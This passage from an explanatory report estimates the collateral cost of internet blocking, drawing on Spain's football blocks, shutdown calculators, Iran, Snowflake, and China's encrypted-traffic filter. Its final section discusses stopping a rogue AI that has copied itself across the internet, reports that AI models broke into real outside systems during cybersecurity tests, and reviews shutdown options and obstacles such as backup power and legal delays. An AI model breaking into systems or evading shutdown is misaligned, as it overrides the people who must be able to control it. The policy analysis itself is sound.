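The cost also depends on whether people find substitutes. Someone who can't open an online shop may buy elsewhere, wait until the match ends or use a VPN. TechRadar's *LaLiga football streaming behind Cloudflare weekend outages* reports that use of Proton VPN rises in Spain on match weekends, though some of those users presumably wanted the pirated match. VPNs may also become less useful as a workaround. In February 2026, LALIGA and Telefónica reportedly obtained orders requiring Proton VPN and NordVPN to block the addresses of 16 streaming sites for users in Spain, which could also block other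 sites at those addresses.

Finally, other services may depend on the blocked one, so a single name can matter more than thousands of others.

### A formula and two invented blocks

A simple formula brings these factors together:

Cost = *U* × *H* × *V* + *D*

- *U* is the average number of people in the area who would be using the service at any moment during the block.
- *H* is the length of the block in hours.
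- *V* is the value each user loses per hour, after allowing for substitutes.
- *D* is the loss in services that depend on the blocked one.

If 10,000 people would each have spent six minutes on a site during a two-hour block, they lose 1,000 user-hours. Dividing by the two hours gives a *U* of 500. An easy mistake is to multiply all 10,000 visitors by two hours, which gives 20,000 user-hours, 20 times the actual loss.

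Suppose block A cuts off a shared address with 100,000 domains, of which 96,000 are idle or have no local visitors. Block B cuts off one payment service for two hours. Few people visit the payment company's own website, but 3,000 online shops use the service at checkout, and each takes an average of $40 an hour through it. The shops would have taken $240,000 during the block. If 70% of the customers pay another way or come back later, the shops lose $72,000 in sales. If they would have kept a quarter of that after paying for the goods, their loss is $18,000.

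| | Block A: shared address | Block B: payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Domains blocked | 100,000 | 1 |
| Users at any moment (*U*) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Hours (*H*) | 2 | 2 |
| Value per user-hour (*V*) | $0.50 | $1 |
| Direct loss (*U* × *H* × *V*) | $2,000 | $400 |
| Loss in dependent services (*D*) | $0 | $18,000 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $18,400 |

Block B costs about nine times as much as block A, even though block A cuts off 100,000 times as many domains. Block B costs more only because of *D*, since block A's direct losses are five times block B's. The result also depends on a guess about how many shoppers came back. If more than about 97% did, block A would cost more.

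The estimated cost of lost access depends on whose losses the assessor includes. If a shopper can't reach one shop's website and buys the same shoes from a competitor, the first shop loses a sale, but the country as a whole may lose almost nothing.

The formula also leaves out what blocking costs the companies that carry it out. In *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) list staff to process blocklists at weekends, changes to equipment, customer complaints and lawsuits. They point out that copyright holders pay none of these costs and so have little reason to ask for narrower blocks.

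### Weighting sites by popularity

Without visitor numbers, an assessor can estimate relative traffic from a ranked list of popular sites. A common approximation treats traffic as inversely proportional to rank, so each site gets a weight of 1 divided by its rank. Blocking 1,000 sites ranked near 500,000 then scores about 1,000 / 500,000, or 0.002, while blocking one site ranked 100th scores 0.01, five times as much.

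This handles idle domains well because they seldom appear on such lists, but the roughly two thirds of OONI's names that came from outside its rankings would get no weight.

A global ranking is a poor guide to local use. For example, the website of a hospital that serves a single Spanish province could fall outside the top million. National rankings would reduce this problem.

Popularity rankings can misjudge the importance of services that people never open in a browser. The Majestic Million, one of the rankings OONI used, is based on links between websites, and hardly anyone links to the server behind a card terminal. A ranking based on DNS lookups can include that server, but the number of lookups depends partly on how the software works. A device that looks up a name every minute can outrank a payment system that keeps one connection open all day. Hospitals, payment companies and government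 login services are therefore worth checking by hand, whatever their rank.

### Hidden dependencies

Two services on the Spanish list, Amazon's S3 file storage and the Terraform software registry, are used mainly by other software, so the harm from blocking them depends on how that software is set up.

A site that keeps files on S3 may or may not break, depending on which machine fetches them. If a web page tells the visitor's browser to load a picture directly from S3, the request starts on the Spanish provider's network, where the block can stop it and leave the picture missing from the page. If the site's own server in Ireland fetches the picture and passes it on, the request to S3 never crosses the Spanish network and the visitor notices nothing.

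Engineers use Terraform to set up cloud machines from written instructions, and it downloads the add-ons it needs from the registry. During a block, an engineer in Spain might be unable to set up a new server or repair a broken one, although machines already running would keep working. A team with saved copies of the add-ons might not notice the block.

OONI's list shows that these names had blocked addresses, but not how many files or downloads failed. A large storage service uses many addresses, so blocking one may cause only occasional failures.

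An online service can fail because it depends on a company its users never deal with. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's largest cloud region disrupted Docker Hub, a registry from which developers download packaged software, according to Docker (2025). The fault broke connections between servers, which a block by Spanish consumer internet providers would mostly not affect, so the worldwide disruption is a poor guide to how much damage a national block would do.

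Blocking can cause a minor fault in a dependent service or stop it from working. During Russia's 2018 campaign against Telegram, the sports site Sports.ru lost a font that it loaded from Google, Meduza reported, while some dental scanners stopped working. Blocks on encrypted connections and VPNs can also disrupt corporate email and the extra security checks people need to log in, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.

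Researchers could find some dependencies by opening a country's main websites in a browser and recording every other domain name each page contacts. Repeating the visits with access to the blocked addresses cut off would show which pages still work. This method would miss phone apps, card terminals and companies' internal systems, whose operators would have to report their dependencies.

### NetBlocks' calculator, COST

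Two public calculators estimate the cost of internet shutdowns. The better known is the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions. Users choose a country, a duration and a type of disruption, such as a total shutdown, a mobile blackout or a social media ban. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates".

COST builds on a 2016 method by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American research group. In an article for CircleID (2016), West estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year cost at least $2.4 billion. The method combines the length of the shutdown, the size of the digital economy and the share of people online, then applies a multiplier for knock-on effects. For African countries, COST can use a version developed by CIPESA, an African research group.

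ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) uses a stripped-down calculation that shows the basic idea. Iran's economy produces about $1,016 million a day, and officials put the digital share at 4%:

0.04 × $1,016 million = $40.6 million a day

COST gives a similar result for Iran. Fox News reported an estimate of $1.56 million an hour, or $37.4 million a day, for the January 2026 shutdown. After the later wartime shutdown had passed 70 days, ThePrint reported a NetBlocks total of more than $2.6 billion, which is about 70 times the January daily rate.

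A constant daily rate is unrealistic. Some customers only postpone their purchases, so the first day may cost less than the modelled amount. After two months, businesses have either found ways around the shutdown or closed permanently. Iran also began restoring access for selected businesses in April.

*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) argues that methods like this don't separate the effect of a shutdown from other things that depress the economy at the same time, such as unrest. It also objects that NetBlocks has not published exactly how COST applies the underlying methods. The latest data update NetBlocks lists is from November 2021, when it loaded figures for 2020 and added a 10% annual increase to its estimates of the digital economy in G20 countries.

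### The Internet Society's calculator, NetLoss

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access, released NetLoss in 2023 as a more rigorous alternative. Governments often shut down the internet when a country is already in trouble, so a simple comparison would blame the shutdown for damage that riots or fighting had caused. The method document from the Internet Society (2025) describes a two-stage model meant to avoid this:

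1. Predict the length of shutdowns from elections, earlier shutdowns and conflict.
2. Estimate how GDP changes with the predicted length, allowing for inflation, education, the age of the population and the share living in cities.

The second stage produces a number, *δ*, for the effect of one extra day. The calculator then works out the loss as follows:

Loss = *δ* × 100 × (annual GDP / 365) × days × type share

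The document's example is a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. With *δ* at −0.0000085, a GDP of $10.19 trillion (adjusted for local prices) and a type share of 35%, the loss comes to $83 million.

The type share is a serious flaw because it is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, which is unrelated to how many people lost access. If national and regional shutdowns had made up 70% of India's events instead of 35%, the estimated cost of the same ten days would have been $166 million.

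The statistics are also weak. The two-stage method works only if the predictors affect GDP solely through shutdowns, but a riot can close shops even when the internet is working. Tagat and colleagues developed an earlier version of the model. For elections, they rely on evidence from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the countries with shutdowns in their data had an average GDP per person of about $7,500, against $23,300 for the others. They say their results are correlations and don't prove that shutdowns caused the losses.

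Their article also gives two very different costs for a one-day shutdown in India. The main text has $68 million, 1/21 of the $1.43 billion from COST, while the appendix has $8.025 billion, more than five times the COST figure. Most of the gap is probably because the main text describes the daily effect as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, while the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is 100 times as much.

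On June 1, 2026, the Internet Society (2026) announced that it was removing its NetLoss calculator from its main menu and country pages, and advised caution in using it. The calculator had put Iran's loss at $1 million a day, while the media were reporting $30–40 million. The organisation is still looking for the cause of the discrepancy.

### Six estimates for one country

Iranian officials and business leaders have given their own cost figures. ASL19 cites estimates by the communications minister and by Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes Abbas Ashtiani, an official of a technology trade body.

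| Source | Cost per day | What it is meant to include |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss | $1 million | Effect on GDP |
| Ashtiani | $10–15 million | Direct, indirect and opportunity losses |
| Communications ministry | $32–38 million | Digital economy, including side effects |
| COST | $37 million | Effect on GDP through the digital economy |
| ASL19 | $41 million | Entire output of the digital economy |
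| Kolahi | $70–80 million | Direct losses of $30–40 million and similar indirect losses |

Four of the six sources give a figure between $30 million and $41 million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. COST and ASL19 both start from the digital economy's share of GDP, so they will tend to agree even if that share is a poor guide to losses. ASL19 treats the ministry's figure as support for its estimate of direct damage, but that figure includes side effects. The ministry's figure for the core digital economy alone was a tenth as large, at $3–4 million a day.

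NetLoss is still the least believable of the six because it implies that Iran lost about 0.1% of its output while connectivity was around 2% of its pre-war level.

### Why the calculators don't suit partial blocks

Both calculators start with figures for a whole economy and scale them down. That is reasonable for a national shutdown, in which nearly everyone loses access to nearly everything online and a VPN doesn't help. For a partial block, an assessor would also need to know how much of the economy depends on the blocked addresses, which neither calculator can supply.

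The share of domains a block affects can't be used to estimate the share of economic output at risk. Suppose a country's digital economy produces $50 million an hour and a block affects 6% of known domains. Taking 6% of the output gives a loss of $3 million an hour. But if those domains account for only 0.1% of online business, no more than $50,000 an hour is at risk. If one of them handles payments for a tenth of online business, up to $5 million an hour is at risk.

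Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* uses COST for a partial restriction anyway. Top10VPN, which reviews VPNs and so has an interest in the subject, put the worldwide cost of shutdowns in 2025 at $19.7 billion, including $3.73 billion for Russia's 16-kilobyte limit on sites behind Cloudflare and other Western services. The Russian figure is almost a fifth of the total, although the site calculated it by treating the limit as a platform outage and called it a "high-level approximation".

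The same report's cost estimates for social media bans count every internet user, including people who don't use the banned service, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. The estimates no longer include a ban after 365 days, on the assumption that users have moved elsewhere. In practice, users would move gradually, many of them in the first week.

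NetLoss has an option for blocked services, but it uses the same formula for every service. Its estimated cost for blocking a chat app for a day would be the same as for blocking a payment company.

For a partial block, it is better to build the estimate from the losses of individual businesses. In Spain in February 2026, Telefónica was blocking addresses during matches, while Mas Orange was blocking very few. An online shop behind an address blocked by Telefónica could compare its sales to the two companies' customers during matches, then make the same comparison at other times to allow for ordinary differences between them. Sales in the following days would show how many customers came back. If a few dozen shops shared their records, they would give a better value for *V* than either calculator.

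### Harms that have no reliable price

Some of the worst harms are hard to include in any total. The Internet Society (2026), in a review of shutdowns from 2019 to 2025, warns that shutdowns can endanger people's health and safety but doesn't count the people harmed. Project DISCO, a technology industry lobby's blog, says the blocks in Spain have hit a national health operator, but it doesn't establish whether any patient missed treatment.

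The main obstacle to estimating the cost of missed emergency care is counting the cases. Governments already put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they decide whether to improve a road, and an assessor could use the same value. But someone would first have to find the patients, establish that the block delayed their care, and judge what would have happened without the delay.

Lost trust is even harder to price because it has no obvious unit. ASL19 argues that repeated shutdowns make investors wary and encourage skilled workers to leave Iran. Those losses may appear years later, mixed with the effects of war and sanctions.

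Leaving such harms out of a total amounts to pricing them at zero, while an invented price makes the total look more complete than it is. An assessor can instead report them on separate lines. For the invented payment block, with some further invented details, the report might look like this:

| Type of harm | Entry |
|---|---|
| Priced | $18,400, or $6,400–$30,400 if between 50% and 90% of customers came back |
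| Counted but not priced | One clinic unable to take online payments for two hours; about 60 patients normally pay in that time |
| Reported but not counted | Complaints that a pharmacy's delivery app failed; number of patients unknown |
| Not investigated | Card terminals and companies' internal systems |

The last line matters because an empty entry for medical harm could mean either that there was none or that nobody checked. If one proposed block is worse than another on every line, the assessor can rank them without a total. Otherwise, whoever orders the block has to decide openly how much money an hour of lost access to a clinic is worth.

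## Estimating the damage before a block is imposed

A judge or regulator has to decide on a block before anyone can measure its harm, so the decision rests on a forecast, even if nobody writes one down. Forecasters can use much of the same data as researchers who measure the damage afterwards, such as records of which domains use which IP addresses. But they also have to guess what the target, the blocker and the internet providers will do.

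### From a list of targets to a trade-off curve

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate targets, with a date and a source for each. Wendzel and colleagues name incomplete and outdated target lists as one reason why filters block the wrong things.
2. Choose the blocking unit, which can be an address, a subnet, a whole autonomous system (AS) or a pattern in the traffic.
3. Map everything else that shares each unit.
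4. Weight those services by how much people in the affected area use them.
5. Add units to the blocklist one at a time, and plot the targets removed against the innocent use lost.

The resulting curve shows where further blocking becomes expensive. Suppose there are 1,000 target machines, and four networks contain 900 of them:

| Network | Targets | Share of the country's web visits |
|---|---|---|
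| Home internet provider A | 300 | 0.2% |
| Large cloud company | 250 | 12% |
| Home internet provider B | 200 | 0.3% |
| Small hosting company | 150 | 0.6% |

If the blocker starts with the networks that have the most targets, the first two blocks remove 550 targets and 12.2% of web visits. Blocking the two home providers first removes 500 targets and only 0.5% of visits. Adding the small hosting company brings the totals to 650 targets and 1.1% of visits. Blocking the cloud company, which has the last 250 targets, removes more than ten times as many visits as the other three blocks combined.

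*Optimal Source-Based Filtering of Malicious Traffic* (Soldo, Argyraki and Markopoulou, 2010) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. It covers blocking the sources of an attack, but the same mathematics applies to destinations. Each bad address gets a negative weight for the benefit of blocking it, and each good address gets a positive weight for the damage. The blocker then looks for the set of address ranges with the lowest total weight, using no more than a fixed number of rules. The number is limited because routers store these rules in expensive memory, and a provider may be able to spare only a few hundred to a few thousand for each customer.

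In one example, nine of the 16 addresses in a run are bad. Seven rules are enough to block all nine and nothing else. With three rules, the best choice also blocks four good addresses, and a single rule blocks all seven good ones. An operator who doesn't need to block every bad address can leave unblocked the ones with the most valuable neighbours.

Soldo and colleagues found efficient ways to solve several versions of the problem, but they assume that the operator already has the list of bad addresses and the weights, which in practice are the hardest parts. The map in step 3 also depends heavily on the list of names behind it. In a 2020 study of shared hosting, Hoang and colleagues found at most 382,000 domains on one address using their own list, which favoured popular sites. The maximum was 3.1 million in a larger public collection and 73.3 million in the largest, where the names at the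 most crowded address belonged to mail servers, not websites.

Some of this uncertainty doesn't matter when a whole AS is blocked, because the block covers every address a site might use in that network. Such a block also removes one way innocent sites might have stayed reachable. For each of the five networks with the most domains, Hoang and colleagues found that about 99% or more of the domains were on none of the other four.

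### Blocking the networks that host Snowflake proxies

The most detailed recent curve comes from Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*. Snowflake helps people in censored countries reach the Tor anonymity network by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers, called proxies. The researchers collected 21,443 proxy addresses over 48 days in May and June 2025 and matched each to its AS. They then added ASes to an imaginary blocklist, starting with the ones they had seen most often, and counted the popular domains hosted in them:

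| ASes blocked | Observed proxies cut off | Top 100 domains affected | Top million domains affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent 1% | 30–31% | None | 2.45% |
| Most frequent 5% | Over 50% | None | About 3.5% |

One percent is only eight or nine networks. Blocking them appears to cause little collateral damage because most of the proxies are on home internet connections, where few people host popular websites. Internet providers' networks had 83% of the observed proxies but under 10% of the domains at any level of popularity. Hosting companies' networks had 13% of the proxies and over 80% of the domains.

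Collateral damage rises sharply when the list includes the large cloud providers. Adding Amazon's main network raised the share of top 100 domains affected from 1.37% to 5.48%, and adding Cloudflare later raised it from 8.22% to 17.81%. These percentages all fit a base of 73 domains rather than 100, perhaps because the other 27 had no usable address. If the base was 73, Amazon added three domains and Cloudflare added seven. The increases are real, but the exact percentages depend on a handful of sites.

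A different blocking order could also cause less collateral damage than the curve shows, because the curve orders networks by how often they appeared and ignores the harm from blocking them. Chen and colleagues point out that a censor who knew which networks hosted popular sites would block Amazon and Cloudflare last.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate counts only web domains. The network with the most observed proxies belongs to Vodafone in Germany. If a country blocked it, few popular websites would become unreachable, but people there could lose direct connections to many German households. Those connections carry video calls, online games, file transfers and remote access to home computers. An employee working from a German home might be unable to reach an office in the blocking country. Such services would probably suffer more than the websites counted in the 2.45% estimate.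 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the wider social and economic costs of blocking residential networks, and they leave the effect on peer-to-peer services to future work.

The benefit in the headline result is also smaller than it looks. A Snowflake user who is offered a blocked proxy can ask for another. If a share *p* of the offers are still usable, and each offer is independent, then:

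Expected retries = (1 − *p*) / *p*

The average user would need 0.43 retries if a censor blocked 30% of proxy offers and one retry if it blocked half, so Snowflake would remain easy to use. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average would exceed 1,000 retries by the end of their measurements, but only if the censor blocked every network in which a proxy had appeared on any earlier day. That might stop Snowflake, but it would also block Amazon and many other hosting companies.

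These figures describe only the proxies the researchers saw. Snowflake had about 160,000 proxies available on an average day in June 2025, and its matching system tends to offer the most stable ones first. The researchers did not block anything, so they had no real outage to compare with the estimate.

### Blocking a pattern of traffic

Some filters ignore addresses and names and block any connection that matches a traffic pattern. To forecast the damage, researchers can test the pattern on ordinary traffic without blocking anything and count the connections it would have blocked.

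In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) estimated the damage from a filter that China introduced in November 2021. The filter targeted censorship circumvention tools that encrypt every byte they send, so their traffic looks random. It had no description of these tools to match, so it examined the first data packet of a connection, exempted anything that looked like ordinary traffic and blocked the rest. For example, it exempted packets that began with six printable characters or with the opening bytes of a common web protocol.

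The researchers worked out the exemptions by sending test packets through the real filter. They then applied the inferred rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder between July and September 2022. The rules would have blocked about 9.7 million of them, or 0.6%.

The researchers expected very few circumvention tools on an American campus, so most of the matches were probably false positives. Repeated openings in the packets support this, since truly random data would rarely begin with the same six bytes twice. One six-byte opening appeared in 479,000 of the matching connections and another in 427,000. To check the rules, the researchers took each of the 442,928 different openings, added random data and sent the result through China's filter. Only one revealed an exemption they had missed.

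When a filter's targets are rare, a false-positive rate of 0.6% can mean that nearly everything it blocks is innocent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 connections comes from a circumvention tool and the filter catches all of them. Out of a million connections, it would block 100 targets and about 6,000 others, so 98% of the blocked connections would be innocent. If the filter examined only traffic in which 5% of connections came from such tools, that share would fall to about 10%.

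China narrowed the filter in this way. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million addresses and found that 98% were unaffected. The affected addresses mostly belonged to companies that rent out virtual servers, where people often set up circumvention tools. Cloudflare and Akamai, which mostly serve established websites, were largely unaffected.

The filter also acted on only about 26% of the connections that matched its rules. The researchers suggest that this saved computing power and reduced the damage. Blocking only some connections would help someone who connects once much more than someone whose software keeps using the same unusual protocol. If each attempt has a 26.3% chance of triggering the filter, the chance of at least one block is 78% after five attempts and 95% after ten.

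Each block lasted 180 seconds and applied only to the same user, server and port, so one false alarm didn't cut off the server's other visitors.

The 0.6% figure is therefore an estimate for a much broader policy than the one China used. It also comes from the traffic of American students and staff, whose software may differ from that of people in China. Because it counts connections, it doesn't show how many people or services would be affected. In slides for a later talk on the same research, Wu dates the end of this kind of blocking to March 15, 2023, so nobody can now check the estimate against the live filter.

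A forecast of the damage from blocking a traffic pattern also depends on whether the filter runs a second test before it blocks. Wendzel and colleagues explain that censors often apply a quick test to most traffic and a more resource-intensive one to whatever looks suspicious. China's earlier system worked this way, sending test messages to a suspected server before blocking it. In more than 99% of Wu and colleagues' tests, the 2021 filter blocked the connection without sending any. Counting the connections that match the quick test would therefore have overstated the damage from the older system, but not from the newer one.

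Waiting for more evidence can also reduce overblocking, but part of the target page may load in the meantime. Siby, Juarez and colleagues (2019), in *Encrypted DNS ⟹ Privacy?*, trained software to recognise websites from the size and timing of encrypted DNS messages. A censor who acts on the first lookup can stop the user from seeing anything, but may confuse the site with others that look similar at that point. To minimise harm to other sites, the censor had to wait for 15% of the messages on average. The main experiments used 1,500 web pages, so a censor facing the whole web would probably find more lookalikes.

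### How one forecast rose from 4% to 30%

Two papers on decoy routing show how much a forecast of collateral damage can depend on its assumptions. A decoy router sits in a cooperating network between the user and a permitted website. The user appears to visit that website, but the router secretly passes the traffic to a forbidden one. A censor can respond by refusing every route that crosses a network with decoy routers, and both papers forecast how much of the rest of the internet it would lose by doing so.

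In *Routing Around Decoys* (2012), Schuchard, Geddes and colleagues concluded that a censoring country would lose very little of the internet by routing around decoy routers. They simulated internet routes using 2011 data and placed the decoys in randomly chosen ASes. If 0.4% to 1% of ASes took part, the country would lose 0.85% to 3.04% of the internet. If 2% took part, China would lose about 4%.

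Houmansadr, Wong and Shmatikov (2014), in *No Direction Home*, reproduced the low figure with randomly placed decoy routers. About 86% of ASes carry no traffic for any other network, so a random choice mostly picks networks that a censor can avoid without losing access to any others. Placing the routers instead in the 2% of ASes that carried the most traffic for China raised the share of destinations China would lose from 4% to 30%. With routers in 1% of ASes, China would lose 18% of destinations, while Venezuela would lose 54% and Syria 87% because smaller countries have fewer alternative routes.

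They also estimated harms that checking only whether a route exists would miss. Even with random placement in 2% of ASes, they estimated that delays on China's routes would increase eightfold on average and 39% of routes would become longer. Dozens of networks (the paper gives 44 in one place and 59 in another) that had carried only their own traffic would have to carry other people's. They doubted that a university's network, for example, could do this even if the government ordered it to.

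These figures, too, rest on assumptions, and on delay data that had gaps. The amount of traffic between networks isn't public, so the researchers assumed it was proportional to the number of addresses in one network multiplied by the number in the other. They also assumed that the censor knew where every decoy router was.

The two papers disagree mainly about who would cooperate, and less about routing. Schuchard and colleagues had also tested placement in the largest networks and found that it could work, but cutting China off from half of the internet would take all 96 of the largest providers, which they considered unrealistic. *The Devil's in The Details* (Gosain, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2014 work for the difficulty of containing China, which would need help from 850 ASes. That is about 2% of the 44,000 ASes that existed when Houmansadr and colleagues wrote. A simulation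 can show the effect of those 850 operators cooperating, but it can't predict whether they would agree to do so.

### Why a forecast goes wrong

A forecast for a fixed list of addresses will quickly become outdated if the target can change addresses. Chen and colleagues found that a list of Snowflake addresses covered 79% of the proxies they saw the next day, but only about 65% two weeks later. Innocent parties at the old addresses would still be blocked.

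How quickly proxies are replaced can matter more than the blocker's effort. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 86% of users' requests failed to get a working proxy straight away when 2.7% of proxies were replaced every hour. At four times that replacement rate, 31% failed, and at a quarter of that rate, nearly all did. The researchers advise using the simulations for comparisons like this, not to predict exact failure rates.

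When a target moves, the blocker may escalate. Russia's 2018 blocklist grew from about 8,000 addresses to roughly 19 million in six days, so even a perfect forecast of the original order would have said almost nothing about the eventual damage. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each stage of escalation a probability. With invented numbers:

| Outcome | Probability | Innocent services lost |
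|---|---|---|
| The blocker stops at single addresses | 65% | 500 |
| The blocker moves on to subnets | 30% | 20,000 |
| The blocker cuts off a whole cloud company | 5% | 400,000 |

The expected loss is 0.65 × 500 + 0.30 × 20,000 + 0.05 × 400,000, or about 26,300 services. That is more than 50 times the loss from the block the authority proposed, and three quarters of the expected loss comes from the least likely outcome. Because nobody has good data for such probabilities, a legal limit on escalation would improve the forecast more than a better map of addresses would.

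Estimates can also be wrong because internet providers carry out the same order differently. Some may block more than the order covers, while others block late or not at all, as happened in Germany in 2003 and Russia in 2018. These errors need not cancel out, because one provider's failure to block does not help the customers of another that blocks too much.

The forecaster is also unlikely to know which other services depend on the blocked ones, so the term *D* in the formula may be little more than a guess.

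### Trials, expiry dates and exemptions

A dry run is the safest way to find some of these errors. The operator runs the proposed rule on live traffic, logs what it would have blocked and lets everything through. Plonka and colleagues' test of three security blocklists is a good model. The lists were four to twelve days old when the queries were made, as a real operator's might be. To protect users, the researchers anonymised their addresses, removed parts of some names and reported only on listed names.

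A dry run can miss infrequent connections. If a payroll system contacts its bank once a month, a one-week test has about a 23% chance of including that connection. A dry run also blocks nothing, so its log can show that an app looked up a listed name, but not whether the app would have stopped working without an answer.

A short real trial can show what a block would disrupt. For example, one provider could apply the block for an hour at an announced time while researchers test the same services on its network and on that of a provider that isn't blocking. Hospitals, payment companies and other critical services could check their own systems and report failures. Clear error messages would help, because without them people may mistake the trial for an ordinary fault and not report it. Plonka and colleagues cite a 2025 recommendation from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, that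 operators use a standard DNS error code to tell users about blocking.

If the trial goes well, the operator can extend it to more providers and longer periods, and stop if the damage exceeds a limit set beforehand. However, a trial warns the target. This matters little for a website that cannot easily move, but a target that can change addresses within minutes may move before the full block begins, and the trial's results would then apply to the wrong addresses.

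Automatic expiry limits the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. In Italy, domains caught by Piracy Shield's lasting blocks had been affected for about 320 days on average. If each block had ended after seven days unless someone checked and renewed it, a mistake could have lasted longer only if the reviewer missed it too. Expiry also protects people who are later assigned an address the target has abandoned. The right period depends on how quickly the target changes address. China's filter used a three-minute period, which suits software that can detect the target again automatically, but not a court that has to examine evidence.

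Exemption lists protect services that the blocker has decided never to cut off. In Soldo and colleagues' method, an operator can exempt an important address by giving it a very large positive weight. Exemptions work best when a few services account for most of the harm, which isn't always the case. In the Colorado data, exempting the most common six-byte opening would have removed 5% of the connections that matched China's rules. Exempting the ten most common would have removed only about 12%, because the remaining connections had hundreds of thousands of different openings.

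Targets can also escape a block by making their traffic fit an exemption. After Wu and colleagues shared their findings, developers of circumvention tools began adding a few printable characters or a familiar protocol header to the start of each connection so that the filter would exempt it. This reportedly still worked in February 2023, more than a year later. Targets could similarly escape by using an exempted cloud company. The blocker then has to accept some missed targets or withdraw the exemption and cause the damage that the exemption was meant to prevent.

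### The missing back-tests

The best evidence for a forecasting method would be a back-test, in which researchers finalize the method, run it on only the data available before a past block, and compare its forecast with what happened. No one appears to have published a back-test of collateral damage forecasts for network blocking.

The closest work is about choosing which domains to seize. Investigators repeatedly took down domains connected with Avalanche, a criminal network that supported botnets, and had to avoid seizing harmless ones. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real World Constraints* describes a model that separates the malicious domains from the benign ones. The model's classifications matched the known ones from the 2017 and 2018 takedowns 97.6% of the time, and the researchers estimated that it would have reduced the manual work for the 2019 takedown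 by 76.9%.

This is a useful test against real cases, but it checks only the first step of the forecasting procedure. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors were benign domains the model would have seized, or how many people used those domains.

Researchers can now use OONI's published data from Spain for a proper back-test. They could take the DNS scan from the day before a match, forecast how many domains each provider would cut off, and compare the forecast with the failures observed during the match.

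An evaluation of the method should also compare it with a simple forecast that the next match will cause the same damage as the last one. The Spanish blocks were so repetitive that this forecast might do well, and a more elaborate method could score highly in Spain without predicting the damage from a new block well. A harder test would use only the first day of each blocking campaign, or the first match after a provider changed what it blocked, as Mas Orange did in late March 2026.

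## What could be estimated for a network action against rogue AI

Here, a rogue AI means an AI system that operates outside human control and has copied itself to machines on the internet. To stop one, a government might block the addresses it uses, cut off the companies that host it or, in the extreme case, disrupt the internet everywhere. Researchers could adapt the methods they use to study football blocks and national censorship to forecast the damage from the smaller steps, but those methods would be much less useful for forecasting the damage from a worldwide disruption.

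Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed intrusions by their own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes the four Anthropic incidents. All of these events were far smaller than the global spread that the most drastic proposals address.

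### RAND's options for cutting the internet

The main discussion of the extreme case is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer looked for actions that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, against an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered nuclear electromagnetic pulses, specialised AI tools, and shutting down the internet through its routing, naming system or physical junctions.

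If all the largest backbone networks withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and Vermeer expects operators' monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically.

An attack on DNS would disable the root servers, the machines at the top of the naming system. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this option more tractable. Lookups would not fail immediately, because many other servers keep copies of the records, but most would probably fail after a day.

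Internet exchange points and undersea cables are the internet's closest equivalent to physical bottlenecks. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, and Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect them all in time to be useful. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably still disrupt most traffic.

Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause severe harm because industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces all rely on the internet. The paper does not quantify that harm, which would depend on which functions failed and for how long.

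The benefit is also doubtful. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the affected machines without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide.

### Narrower steps

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but suggests they would probably be better where authorities can identify specific targets. Other papers on emergency response focus on such measures. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose finding the hardware an AI is running on, for example from its IP address, and requiring cloud companies to verify their customers. They consider shutting down data centres relatively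 straightforward if the AI runs only there, but are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible if it has spread widely to personal computers.

Even in data centres there is no single off switch, because a company can turn off individual servers but a powerful AI may run on many (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Emergency shutdowns are routine in some other industries, such as refineries and chemical plants (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026). But a refinery's operator has a good idea of what a shutdown will stop, whereas nobody has a full list of what depends on a large cloud company's addresses.

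The law may also slow a shutdown. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that US federal and state officials could not lawfully cut an AI's electricity quickly. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. On-site backup power could also keep the AI running, as it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Backup power would not defeat a network block, but officials would still have to locate the AI. If they also needed a court order, their list of targets would become more out of date while they waited.

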